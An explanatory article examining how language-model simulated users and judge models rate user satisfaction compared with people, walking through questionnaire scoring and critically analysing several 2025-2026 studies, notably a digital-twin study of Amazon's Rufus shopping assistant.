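# Do language models rate satisfaction lower than people do? Self-preference and AI-based user-experience testing

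## How satisfaction is measured and how a language model comes to rate it

In a usability test, people try to complete a task with a product, such as a website or a chatbot. Testers record whether they finish, how long they take and where they get stuck, then give them a questionnaire that usually covers satisfaction. In the past few years, companies and researchers have begun to use large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for both parts of the test. A model can play the customer and fill in the questionnaire, or it can read the log of a real customer's session and estimate that customer's answers.

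Researchers have not yet settled whether such answers can substitute for people's. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported that models imitating real shoppers "tended to rate their own satisfaction more conservatively" than the shoppers did, while other studies have found model ratings too generous. Separate research has found that models acting as graders often favour their own text. These are mostly different subjects, although the phrase "their own satisfaction" can suggest that both involve a model grading itself. They differ because of what satisfaction is and how people measure it.

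### What the word covers

The usual definition of usability comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed in 2023 and left in force. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can use a system, product or service to reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness" with which users reach the goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using it meet their needs and expectations. The standard also defines a user as a person.

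Someone other than the user can check effectiveness, meaning whether the task was completed. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that run errands in a web browser. On 36 of its 74 tasks, a small program inspected the website afterwards to check the outcome, such as whether an email had been sent. In one task, a language model played a retiree who wanted to hire somebody on a freelancing site but wanted to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent drafted the offer and stopped. The program recorded a failure, but the simulated customer rated the session 5 out of 5. Other customers were dissatisfied even though the agent did everything they required. Of 646 sessions in which the agent met every requirement, only 62.7% earned the top rating, and 25.9% earned a 3 or lower. Because the customers were language models, these results are weak evidence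 of how people feel, but they do show that task completion and user satisfaction are different measurements.

Satisfaction is defined by the user's own responses and expectations, so no program can inspect it directly. A researcher could record heart rate or count angry clicks, but these measure satisfaction only if someone has shown that they track what users report. Observers can't reliably determine a user's satisfaction either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two paid annotators read each pair of conversations and picked the one they thought the user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

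Users' own ratings are also inconsistent. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, describes a participant who returned to their own conversation weeks later and tried to give the same answers. They matched about 80% of their original two-way judgements. They also matched their original rating of clarity, but not their rating of fit. This is one person and one conversation, so it is very weak evidence of how large the noise is. But some of the difference between any model's rating and a user's will be due to the user's own inconsistency, and there is no better measure to use instead.

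### The questionnaires

Most satisfaction questionnaires present a statement ("the system was easy to use") and offer five answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Brooke (1995) points out in *SUS* that a proper Likert scale requires choosing statements on which people reliably give extreme answers, though people often use the name for any item in this format. To build his System Usability Scale, or SUS, he had twenty colleagues at the computer maker Digital Equipment rate two programs on 50 candidate statements. Everybody thought one program was easy to use, and the other was almost impossible to use. Brooke kept the ten statements that drew the most extreme answers. Half of them praise the system and half criticise it, so that respondents have to read each one before answering.

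The scoring rule follows from that alternation. On odd-numbered items, which praise, the contribution is the answer minus 1. On even-numbered items, which criticise, it is 5 minus the answer. Each item therefore adds between 0 and 4 points, the ten together add up to 40 at most, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches the total to a range of 0 to 100:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum over odd items of (answer − 1) + sum over even items of (5 − answer)]

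Brooke's own worked example runs as follows.

| Item, shortened | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it frequently | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Easy to use | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 4 | 1 |
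| 9. Felt very confident | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Needed to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 22 |

The score is 22 × 2.5 = 55. That number does not show that this respondent felt confident and wanted to use the system often but found it complex and cumbersome. Brooke nevertheless warns that scores for individual items mean nothing on their own. This matters because researchers who test simulated users tend to borrow single items. Sun and colleagues did so, and their results therefore cannot be read on the 0-to-100 scale.

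The other questionnaire they borrowed from is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which came out of aviation research and measures workload, or how demanding a task is for the person doing it. NASA's manual has participants mark six lines, each scored from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance (running from good to poor), effort and frustration. Participants then choose, from each of the 15 possible pairs of factors, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times participants choose a factor, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

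For example, if someone rates mental demand 70, effort 60, time pressure 40, performance 30, frustration 20 and physical demand 10, and the weights in that order are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 790 and the score is 52.7. A plain average of the same six ratings is 38.3. Many researchers use the plain average because it is simpler. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies comparing the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and about the same in the rest, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick."

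According to the manual's script for participants, the questionnaire exists because each person experiences workload individually. There are therefore "no effective 'rulers'" for it, and one way to find out is to ask. Hart adds that the answers can differ from what performance suggests. For example, watching a quiet screen looks undemanding, but boredom can make it exhausting.

That split between outcome and experience appears in nearly all the evidence on model ratings. An outcome rating covers what the user ended up with, such as the product they chose or whether the task succeeded. An experience rating covers how the interaction went, including ease, enjoyment, trust and how human the assistant seemed. Outcomes are easier to rate from a transcript alone. When Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) pooled several raters' scores in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational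 Recommender Systems?*, reliability was moderate for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, but much lower for humanness and rapport. They also found a strong halo effect, in which ratings of many supposedly separate dimensions reflected one general impression of quality. A bare "how satisfied were you?" item doesn't fit cleanly into either type. Müller and colleagues group it with the outcomes, but a respondent could also be thinking of a tiresome conversation.

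### Judge models and simulated users

A judge model is a language model used to score or compare outputs or sessions. A simulated user is a language model that plays the role of a user, carrying out a task with a product and possibly answering a survey afterward. A digital twin is a simulated user given the profile of a particular real person so that a researcher can compare the two.

*UXAgent* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how simulated users work. A researcher supplies an example persona and a mix of demographics, and the software writes as many more personas as the test needs, up to thousands. Each persona is given to a language model connected to a real web browser. The model receives a simplified version of the page, notes what is there, makes or revises a plan, clicks or types something, and starts again with the new page. A slower process runs alongside and reflects on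 what has happened so far. The researcher can replay the session afterwards or interview the simulated user about it. Lu and colleagues present this as a rehearsal for a study with people and say explicitly that it does not replace one.

Other studies ask the model for a score directly. In *Avenir-UX*, Tan, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to check camping availability for four people on the US government site Recreation.gov, rate the ease of each step from 1 to 7, and fill in the SUS at the end. Its ease rating dropped from 7 to 1 when it reached the date picker. Its final SUS score was 55, coincidentally the same as in Brooke's example. That score earns a D on a grading scale that other researchers derived from 446 human studies. Tan and colleagues report no scores from people for the same task, so the agent's 55 could be too low, too high or about right.

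Speed is the main attraction. Sun and colleagues note that companies release new features for AI assistants weekly or even daily, while a conventional study takes weeks of planning, recruitment and analysis. Saving money matters too, though participants' pay is a smaller part of this than one might expect. Sun and colleagues paid $15.50 an hour for sessions averaging 37.5 minutes, or just under $10 a person. Li and colleagues estimate that all their simulated customers and judge models together cost about $202 for 3,330 sessions, or six cents each. The agents under test cost far more, at $4,737 for the eight of the nine models that had a list price. Payments to participants don't include staff time or reflect how hard it can be to find, say, enough older adults willing to take the test.

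Judge models can estimate satisfaction for customers who never fill in surveys. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to read customer-service transcripts and estimate the customer's satisfaction overall and with four parts of the experience: the service agent's handling, the outcome, the product, and the effort involved. The study checked the estimates against ratings from customers who had answered a survey, then applied the model to everyone. Customers who never answered averaged 2.91, compared with 3.62 for those who did. Nobody can check the estimates for customers who never answered, but if they are accurate, the company's surveys had overstated satisfaction.

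### Three ratings that sound like one

Suppose a shopper, Dana, asks a store's AI assistant for a waterproof hiking jacket under $200. The assistant starts with men's jackets, she corrects it, and a few messages later she buys one for $170. In a survey afterward, she rates the jacket 5 out of 5 and the conversation 3. A language model can produce a "satisfaction score" here in three quite different ways.

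In the first, the store builds a digital twin of Dana and sends it to the same assistant with the same errand. The twin holds its own conversation, picks a jacket and answers the survey as Dana, giving the jacket a 4. This in-role rating is one point lower than Dana's, but the twin may have had a different conversation and picked a different jacket, so the gap may reflect those differences as well as how the model rates.

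In the second, a judge model reads the log of Dana's own session and makes an outside estimate of how satisfied she was with the jacket. It again answers 4. Because Dana and the judge are rating the same session, the missing point is either the judge's error about Dana or variation in her own answer. Human annotators get similar instructions. The labelling protocol in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers conversations between programmers and AI assistants, has them label the user's perceived satisfaction, regardless of whether the assistant's answer was correct.

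In the third case, the store asks the model that wrote the assistant's replies to grade them for helpfulness, and it gives them a 4. This is a self-score. It isn't comparable to Dana's ratings, because she rated a jacket and a conversation, while the model graded text.

In-character ratings and outside estimates of satisfaction can differ even when the same model produces both. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra to play each customer and rate the session in character, then had a fresh instance with no memory of the conversation rate it from outside. Two human annotators rated a subset of the sessions. Their scores exactly matched the in-character rating about 37% of the time and the outside judge's rating 49% and 58% of the time. The annotators were also rating from outside, which may explain why they agreed more often with the outside judge. The in-character ratings were better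 at separating successful sessions from failed ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated customer having the full original task and rating the session against it.

That measure could also mislead. In 138 sessions, the agent correctly stopped before submitting something because the customer had asked it to. The simulated customers rated these sessions 3.69 on average, but the average fell to 1.86 after the researchers showed them that nothing on the site had changed, even though the agent had followed their instructions.

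None of these ratings is evidence that a model felt satisfied or dissatisfied. Li and colleagues instructed the model to stay in character, so the retiree's 5 for the freelancing site is what the model produced as a plausible answer for such a person. The same model could have given a 2 with another profile. Whether language models feel anything is a separate question, which can't be settled by having them fill in a survey on somebody else's behalf.

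Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality. Measuring it requires the judge's scores for both its own text and equally good text it didn't write, so self-scores alone are not enough. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, had GPT-5.3 grade its own replies to 3,000 posts and had Qwen3.8-Max, a model from another developer, grade the same replies. Qwen's scores were 0.1 to 0.5 points higher, depending on the item. GPT-5.3 may grade its own replies more harshly than those of other models, or it may grade all replies harshly. Determining which would require its grades for other models' replies.

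Self-preference doesn't automatically extend to the other two ratings. It would affect an outside estimate only if the judge were the same model as the assistant in the log, or a closely related one, and if its preference for that kind of text influenced its guess about how Dana felt. A store that knows which models it is running can quickly check the first condition. With an in-role rating, a different model usually writes the assistant's replies, and the twin produces only its half of the conversation and its choice of jacket. If self-preference extended to those, it should raise the twin's rating of the jacket, but the ratings that Sun and colleagues called conservative were lower than people's.

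## The shopping-assistant study behind the claim

Sun and colleagues' claim that simulated shoppers rated their own satisfaction conservatively is based on one survey question in a single study, from September 2025. The question was about the product each shopper had picked. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their products 4.5 on average, and the digital twins imitating them rated theirs 3.97. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful, enjoyable or trustworthy they found the shopping assistant. A few sentences in the same paper give the opposite result for satisfaction with the product.

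### Forty people and their twins

The assistant was Rufus, the chatbot built into Amazon's shopping site. Sun and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and analysed the 40, aged 21 to 59, who finished every task and survey. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the other ten dropped out. If some of them gave up because Rufus annoyed them, the remaining ratings are too high.

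Each person did two shopping tasks with Rufus. One group looked for a $400 monitor and an outfit for a green-themed summer wedding, and the other looked for an $800 office chair and a waterproof hiking jacket. The outfit and the jacket each had a $200 limit. Everyone therefore had one practical purchase and one that was more a matter of taste. They only had to add the product to the cart, so nobody paid for anything or tried it on. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolls and typing, and sometimes showed a pop-up question about why they had just clicked. A session took about six minutes, and a survey followed each task.

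To build the twins, Sun and colleagues gave participants a 15-minute questionnaire. It covered demographics, shopping habits and attitudes, 50 statements about personality, and how confident participants felt about choosing each kind of product. Participants also described themselves and their daily routine in a few sentences each. The researchers turned all this into a written description of a person for the model to play, such as a 34-year-old professional who prefers eco-friendly products and cares about display quality.

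The descriptions also drew on the shopping sessions. Sun and colleagues list interaction records and post-task feedback among their materials, and they inferred preferences from people's behaviour, such as whether they cared most about price or stuck to certain brands. Bhatia (2026), in *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, gives a similar list, based on an interview with Dakuo Wang, one of the study's authors. This makes the study a fairly easy test for the twins, because a company that wants to test a product before anyone has used it won't have such records. Sun and colleagues don't specify whether the model also received people's numerical ratings. If it did, it's even more surprising that the model's own ratings were lower.

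The twins ran on UXAgent, the simulated-user software described in the previous section, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At every step, the model chose one of six actions: click, type, type and submit, clear a field, go back or stop. Sun and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.2. At that setting, a model usually picks the most likely word, so repeated runs tend to be similar.

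After each task, they had the model review the record of its session and answer the same survey as the person, in character. They call this "Agent-as-a-Judge", but the model playing the shopper gives the rating, rather than a separate judge model. Forty twins did two tasks each, producing 80 sessions to compare with the 80 from people.

### How closely the twins followed their people

The table gives averages per session, with standard deviations in brackets.

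| Measure | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chosen product (1 to 5) | 4.5 (0.91) | 3.97 (0.59) |
| Messages sent to Rufus | 1.9 (1.2) | 2.1 (1.3) |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 (4.7) | 7.8 (2.3) |
| Characters in all messages | 120 (60) | 218 (123) |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 (1.0) | 1.9 (1.3) |
| Related questions asked | 0.13 (0.7) | 0.78 (0.8) |
| All clicks | 11.7 (5.3) | 5.6 (3.7) |

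The twins opened with a short, tidy request and then worked through more of Rufus's suggestions than people did. Overall, people clicked about twice as much as the twins. According to Bhatia, people misclicked, looked at things outside their budget and opened products they did not intend to buy, while no twin did any of this.

Sun and colleagues also compared the order of actions using an edit distance, which counts the steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. They scaled it so that 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. The average was 0.89, which is high, but they give no figure for two people doing the same task, who might also differ a lot. Matching a model to one customer's actions step by step is a separate research problem. To study it, Lu, Huang and colleagues, including Wang, built a dataset and benchmark of real online customers'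 behaviour in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026).

The person and their twin picked exactly the same product in only one of 80 pairs (1.3%). Exact matching is a strict test, since Amazon sells many near-identical products. In another pair, the person chose an LG 4K monitor and the twin chose an MSI 4K monitor, and either might have suited that person well.

A more useful comparison is how often two strangers picked the same product. Sun and colleagues report that 23% of people's selections, or about 18 of the 80, were duplicates. If 20 people did each task and the duplicates came only in pairs, which gives the fewest possible matches, two randomly chosen people doing the same task would have picked the same product about 1.2% of the time. One match in 80 between a person and their twin is too few to estimate a rate from, but it gives no sign that a twin predicted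 its own person's choice any better than another participant would have. Of the twins' selections, 45% were duplicates of another twin's.

The most flattering result is an F1 score of 0.9 for whether the shopper decided to buy. F1 combines precision (of the sessions where the twin bought, the share where the person did too) and recall (of the sessions where the person bought, the share where the twin did too):

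F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This score is close to meaningless here, because Sun and colleagues also report that every participant picked a product, so there were no refusals for the twins to predict. A program that added a product to the cart every time, without reading the persona, would have scored 1. The 0.9 is also inconsistent with their other figures. They write that the twins added a product in 76 of 80 sessions, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of about 0.97.

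### Is the gap in satisfaction real?

The gap between 4.5 and 3.97 is 0.53 points. To see how large that is relative to the spread of the ratings, one divides it by the two groups' pooled standard deviation:

0.53 ÷ √[(0.91² + 0.59²) ÷ 2] = 0.53 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.69

By the usual rule of thumb, that is a medium-to-large difference. Whether it could be chance depends on how many independent ratings there were. Welch's t-test, which Sun and colleagues used, divides the gap by its standard error:

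t = 0.53 ÷ √(0.91²/n + 0.59²/n)

With n = 80 sessions on each side, t is about 4.4 and p is about 0.00002. But each person rated two products, and somebody who is easy to please will probably rate both highly, so the second rating adds less information than the first. If r is the correlation between a person's two ratings, the 80 ratings are equivalent to about 80 ÷ (1 + r) independent ones. In the worst case, r is 1 and the ratings are equivalent to only 40, one per person, which makes t about 3.1 and p about 0.003.

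Sun and colleagues report p < 0.001, which holds unless r is above roughly 0.6. They don't report r. Their survey had 14 rated items, and with so many comparisons one or two may look significant by chance. The standard strict correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 14, giving 0.0036, and the gap narrowly passes even in the worst case. I would call it a real difference between these people and these twins, of between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

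If everyone answered in whole numbers, the averages and standard deviations also limit what the individual ratings could have been. Any rating other than 4 is at least one point away from 4, so a group with an average of 3.97 and a standard deviation of only 0.59 can't contain many of them. At least about 65% of the twins' ratings must have been 4, and similar arithmetic shows that at least about 60% of the people's ratings were 5. The survey labelled 4 "somewhat satisfied" and 5 "very satisfied". So the typical person was very satisfied, the typical twin was somewhat satisfied, and a few unhappy people pulled the human average down. The twins' ratings were also less spread out than the people's, a pattern called range compression that needs separate treatment.

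An average gap also can't show whether the twins of dissatisfied people were dissatisfied. Showing that requires the correlation between each person's rating and their own twin's, which Sun and colleagues don't report. They describe their test as paired in one sentence, which would mean comparing each person with their own twin, but they report results from Welch's test, which treats the two groups as unrelated.

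The items with no significant difference between the twins and people included whether Rufus's replies matched the query and were coherent, whether the interaction was enjoyable, whether Rufus was helpful and whether the shopper trusted it. All had p-values above 0.1. If the answers were about as spread out as the satisfaction ratings, a 0.2-point gap between the averages could still have produced p-values that high. The twins may have been close to people on these items, but the study is too small to establish that they were the same.

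### Conflicting statements in the paper

The paper's conclusion misstates its findings. Sun and colleagues write there that people reported higher satisfaction and trust than the twins, but in the next sentence they write that the models "systematically overestimated satisfaction and helpfulness". In their results, neither trust nor helpfulness differed significantly. They make a similar error right after giving the twins' average of 3.97, when they describe the twins as tending to rate outcomes more positively than people, who averaged 4.5.

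The twins rated their products lower, according to both the numbers and Bhatia's report of the interview with Wang seven months later. The mistaken sentences may be left over from what the researchers expected to find. In describing their planned analysis, they give twins "consistently rating satisfaction higher" as an example of what the comparison might pick up.

A second contradiction is harder to resolve. Participants and twins rated the statement "I prefer the assistant over traditional search or manual browsing", and their ratings differed significantly (p < 0.001). Sun and colleagues write in the introduction, and in the heading over the survey results, that the twins preferred Rufus to ordinary search more strongly than people did. In the paragraph under that heading, they write that people had the stronger preference and that the twins underrated Rufus's advantage over search. A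 higher number meant a stronger preference for Rufus, so reverse scoring doesn't explain the contradiction. Sun and colleagues report the p-value in the text but not the two averages, and Bhatia doesn't report a result for this item.

The comments support the heading. Many twins wrote that Rufus organised information better than searching by hand, while several people complained that they could see fewer options at a time. But comments are weak evidence about ratings in this study, since the twins praised Rufus warmly and still rated their products lower than people did. I lean towards the heading, without much confidence.

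The meaning of "conservative" depends on which direction is correct. If the paragraph is right, the twins gave lower ratings than people on both items that differed, which would look like they were harsher raters in general. If the heading is right, they rated the product lower and the assistant higher than people did, and no single adjustment to their scores could correct both.

Sun and colleagues also make smaller slips. They report that twins put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, but also write that twins did so in every session. They give the overlap in products as 1.3% in the results and 2% in the discussion, and the average shopping time as both 341 and 376 seconds. They also describe building twins from 50 participants, although they analysed 40. None of this changes the satisfaction averages, but it is a reason to trust the numbers over the prose and not to rely heavily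 on any one sentence.

### Why the twins' ratings might have been lower

The most obvious explanation is that the twins chose different products, as Dana's twin did. This happened in 79 of the 80 pairs, and the twins may have chosen worse. Their choices were also more alike than people's, even though their personas differed, which suggests that the choices suited each individual less well.

Researchers could easily test whether the gap comes from the products the twins chose or from how the model rates products. They could show people the products their twins picked and ask how satisfied they would be with them. They could also give each twin the record of its person's session and have it rate, in character, the product that person chose. If the gap disappeared in the second test, the twins' choices would be the cause, and if it stayed, the cause would be how the model rates. Sun and colleagues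 ran neither test, and with only one matching pair, their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

People also had the advantage of choosing for themselves. Someone looking for a wedding outfit can stop when they see one they love, and they will then almost certainly rate their satisfaction a 5. A persona may include age, income and 50 answers about personality without showing whether the person likes wrap dresses. If the twin can check only that a dress is green and under $200, "somewhat satisfied" is a reasonable answer. The twins also worked from simplified text that kept product titles and buttons but dropped the page's styling, which makes clothes hard to judge. If this explanation is right, the gap should be wider for the outfit and the jacket than for the monitor and the chair, but Sun and colleagues don't break the ratings down by task.

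The people's ratings may also have been inaccurate. They never paid for the jacket or wore it on a hike, so their 4.5 reflects satisfaction with a product page, and survey respondents can be generous. The study has no independent measure of product quality, so it can show only that the twins rated more severely than these people did.

All 40 twins ran on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025 and which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The researchers mention the low temperature only for the browsing, but if they also used it for the survey, it probably made the twins' answers more alike too. Changing the model that plays the user can change a test's result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that AI agents' success rates on simulated retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.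 Success rates aren't satisfaction ratings, so this doesn't show whether another model would have raised or lowered the 3.97, but it makes it risky to attribute the gap to language models in general. The models that ran Rufus could matter too, though more for ratings of its replies than for ratings of a jacket.

Finally, the Rufus study tested only one assistant, and most people liked what they got from it, so a twin that couldn't tell good from bad would have looked much like one that could. Suppose a model answers 4 whenever nothing has gone badly wrong. It would look severe next to people who average 4.5, but generous next to people who average 3 with a worse product. To tell this habit from real severity, researchers need to test a bad product as well as a good one. For *ConvApparel* (2026), researchers paid people to shop for clothes through a chatbot, as if for themselves, and randomly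 sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one. People's ratings of satisfaction and frustration differed between the two assistants (both p < 0.001), so twins of those shoppers could be tested on whether their ratings differed too.

I think a default answer of 4 is at least part of the explanation. The twins shopped for four very different things, on behalf of 40 different people, and still gave the same rating in nearly two thirds of sessions or more. I would expect the ratings to vary more if the twins had been judging how well each product suited each person. But they also often picked the same products as each other, which would make their ratings more alike, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

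### Lower scores and warmer comments

Sun and colleagues found that in written comments, the twins consistently described Rufus as efficient and well organised and rarely mentioned frustration. Twins praised its "curated, categorized recommendations" and expected to use such assistants more in future. People also liked the efficiency, and one compared Rufus to having a personal shopper, but they had complaints too. Two were annoyed that Rufus got their gender wrong. At first it showed one of them men's clothes, and it assumed the other was a woman while they were looking for a wedding outfit. Some people worried that shopping assistants might manipulate them.

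These comments don't contradict the lower ratings. People wrote them in response to the survey's open questions about when the assistant had been helpful or frustrating and whether they would shop differently in future, whereas the 3.97 was a rating of the product.

It is harder to explain why people rated Rufus about as helpful and enjoyable as the twins did, even though people's comments were more critical. Many of them probably liked Rufus overall and mentioned a fault because they were asked about faults. Sun and colleagues summarise and quote the comments but don't count the negative ones, so it is unclear how common the complaints were.

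According to Bhatia, Wang's explanation is that current agents are too obedient. They follow instructions and stay within the task, without the curiosity and irritation of real shoppers. That fits the comments and the lack of misclicks, but it doesn't explain why an obedient agent would rate its own purchase lower. Bhatia wrote for Prolific, which recruited the participants and makes its money supplying people for such studies, so it has an interest in the conclusion that human testers remain necessary. Sun and colleagues also reached that conclusion in the original paper, which recommends using twins for early feedback and treating their ratings as "directional signals rather than definitive judgments".

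For a team working on Rufus, the missing complaints would probably be a bigger problem than the lower score. The twins had their own conversations, so they may never have encountered the gender mistakes, or they may have encountered them without complaining. Adding half a point to their ratings would bring the average in line with people's, but the team still wouldn't know that Rufus was showing some customers the wrong clothes.

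## How model ratings of conversations compare with users' ratings

The Rufus study couldn't separate which products the twins chose from how they rated them. A cleaner test is to have a model rate a conversation that a person has already had and rated, so that any difference in the ratings comes from the raters.

Several studies from 2026 compared models' ratings with users' ratings, and the results differed. Models rated coding sessions lower than the users did, conversations with a robot mostly higher, and customer-care chats about the same on average.

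A model can match the average level of people's ratings but get their order wrong, or the reverse. If three customers give 5, 4 and 3 and a model gives 4, 3 and 2, the model rates each a point too low but ranks them correctly. If it gives all three a 4, its average is right, but its ratings don't show which customers were less satisfied. Comparing averages reveals errors in level, while a correlation reveals errors in order. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

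### Customer service with role-playing customers

The largest study of this kind, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people in the United States did. One of them, for example, had to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three people separately did each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations, and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in all of them.

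Afterwards, everyone answered eight multiple-choice questions about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient it was, how many clarifying questions it asked, how much effort those took to answer, how smooth the interaction was, whether the agent felt human-like, how well it did overall, and whether the person would use it again. Language models then answered the same questions about the same conversations. The questions were worded for the customer ("your task"), but the models had not taken part in the conversations, so their answers are outside estimates.

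To compare the answers, Zhou and colleagues converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean absolute error, or MAE. This is the average distance between the model's rating *m* and the person's rating *h*:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |*m* − *h*|

If a person answers "maybe" to using the agent again (0.5) and the model answers "yes" (0.75), the error is 0.25. The error is the same if the model answers "no", so the MAE doesn't show whether a model rates lower or higher than people do. To check this, the researchers looked at the signed differences for one model, GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was close to average.

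GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did. The question had only three options (no, partially and yes), so this is 55% of the scale. Its ratings were also higher than people's for using the agent again, by 0.83 points (about a fifth of that scale), and for overall performance, by 18% of the scale. Its ratings for whether the agent had completed the task were 0.15 points lower.

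That last gap is less than 4% of the scale if the five answers are a point apart, and it has no reported margin of error. The answers are also awkward to score. The first is "no" because of a policy that the agent explained, followed by failed, partly done, done and better than expected. If the scores follow that order, an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund gets the lowest score. It is also unclear whether people were the more accurate raters. τ-bench automatically checks whether the company's database ended up as it should, and people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. However, later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring, so the check isn't fully reliable either.

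The human-likeness gap is much too large to dismiss in this way. If anything, the study may understate it. Zhou and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to screen the people's sessions and kept only those that passed. GPT-5 checked, among other things, whether the survey answers reflected the conversation. One of the researchers also labelled 51 sessions by hand. GPT-5 rejected 15 of these, including six that the researcher would have kept. This screening could remove people whose ratings are sincere but look odd to a model.

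The study covered 31 models, and newer ones did not agree with people more closely than older ones. On a scale where 100 means no error, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, did best with 78.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 72.1. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 61.6 and 72.8. The paper gives 97.4 for agreement among people, which is hard to believe for individual ratings because people who had separate conversations would need to give the same answer about 90% of the time on scales with three to five options. The figure probably compares group averages, so it isn't a fair target for the models.

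Zhou and colleagues also had the models play the customers, and found that this put the agent in what they call "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most general-purpose models and reached 77.8% with the most helpful ones. Real customers sent messages of three words or fewer more often than GPT-4o did (29.0% of messages against 1.0%) and were polite less often (15.3% against 49.0%). In one task, a customer returning an air purifier gave the agent fragments, such as a name and a postcode, and needed eight messages, while GPT-4o wrote full, friendly sentences and needed three.

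A company that has a simulated user both hold the conversation and rate it may therefore get results that are too favorable for two reasons. The agent does better than it would with people, and the simulated user rates its manner higher than people would. Easy conversations can't explain the Rufus twins' lower product ratings, though, since they should have raised those ratings.

### Conversations with a robot

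*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) changed the point of view from which conversations were rated. It used transcripts from an existing dataset of 25 older adults, aged 75 on average, each chatting in Swedish for about seven minutes with a social robot running on GPT-3.5. The adults had rated their satisfaction, enjoyment and interest, and how strange it felt to talk to a robot. Three experts had rated the overall quality of each conversation.

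The researchers translated the transcripts into English with Google Translate and asked five models to rate each conversation five times from the robot's point of view. The statement "I enjoyed talking with the robot", for example, became "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". The models were still guessing how somebody else felt, even though they answered as the robot. Removing the robot persona from the prompt made no significant difference.

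The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Comfort is the strangeness question with its scale reversed, so a high score means that talking to the robot did not feel strange. The average gap is calculated from the averages above it.

| Rater | Satisfaction | Enjoyment | Interest | Comfort | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (experts for quality) | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.69 |
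| GPT-3.5 | 4.02 | 3.96 | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.06 | 4.00 | 4.15 | 4.14 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o | 3.77 | 3.74 | 3.69 | 3.98 | 3.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 3.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.60 | 3.32 | 3.38 | 3.60 | 3.32 |
| Average gap, models minus people | +0.51 | −0.33 | +0.60 | +0.93 | −0.05 |
| Correlation with people, lowest to highest | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.34 to 0.67 | −0.67 to −0.44 | −0.33 to −0.21 |

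The models rated satisfaction, interest and comfort higher than people did. Lockwood and colleagues name enjoyment as the only item the models rated lower, although GPT-4o-mini matched people exactly on it. The models' average for quality was also slightly below the experts'. People gave enjoyment their highest scores. Across the questions, the models' averages stayed between 3.6 and 3.9, while people's ranged from 3.0 to 4.0.

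The two Claude models gave lower ratings than GPT-3.5 on every question. This brought their ratings closer to users' ratings on satisfaction, interest and comfort but further away on enjoyment, which Claude Sonnet underrated by 0.67 points. The change looks more like a general downward shift than more accurate estimates of how each person felt, although the more capable models' ratings also correlated more strongly with users' ratings on satisfaction, enjoyment and interest.

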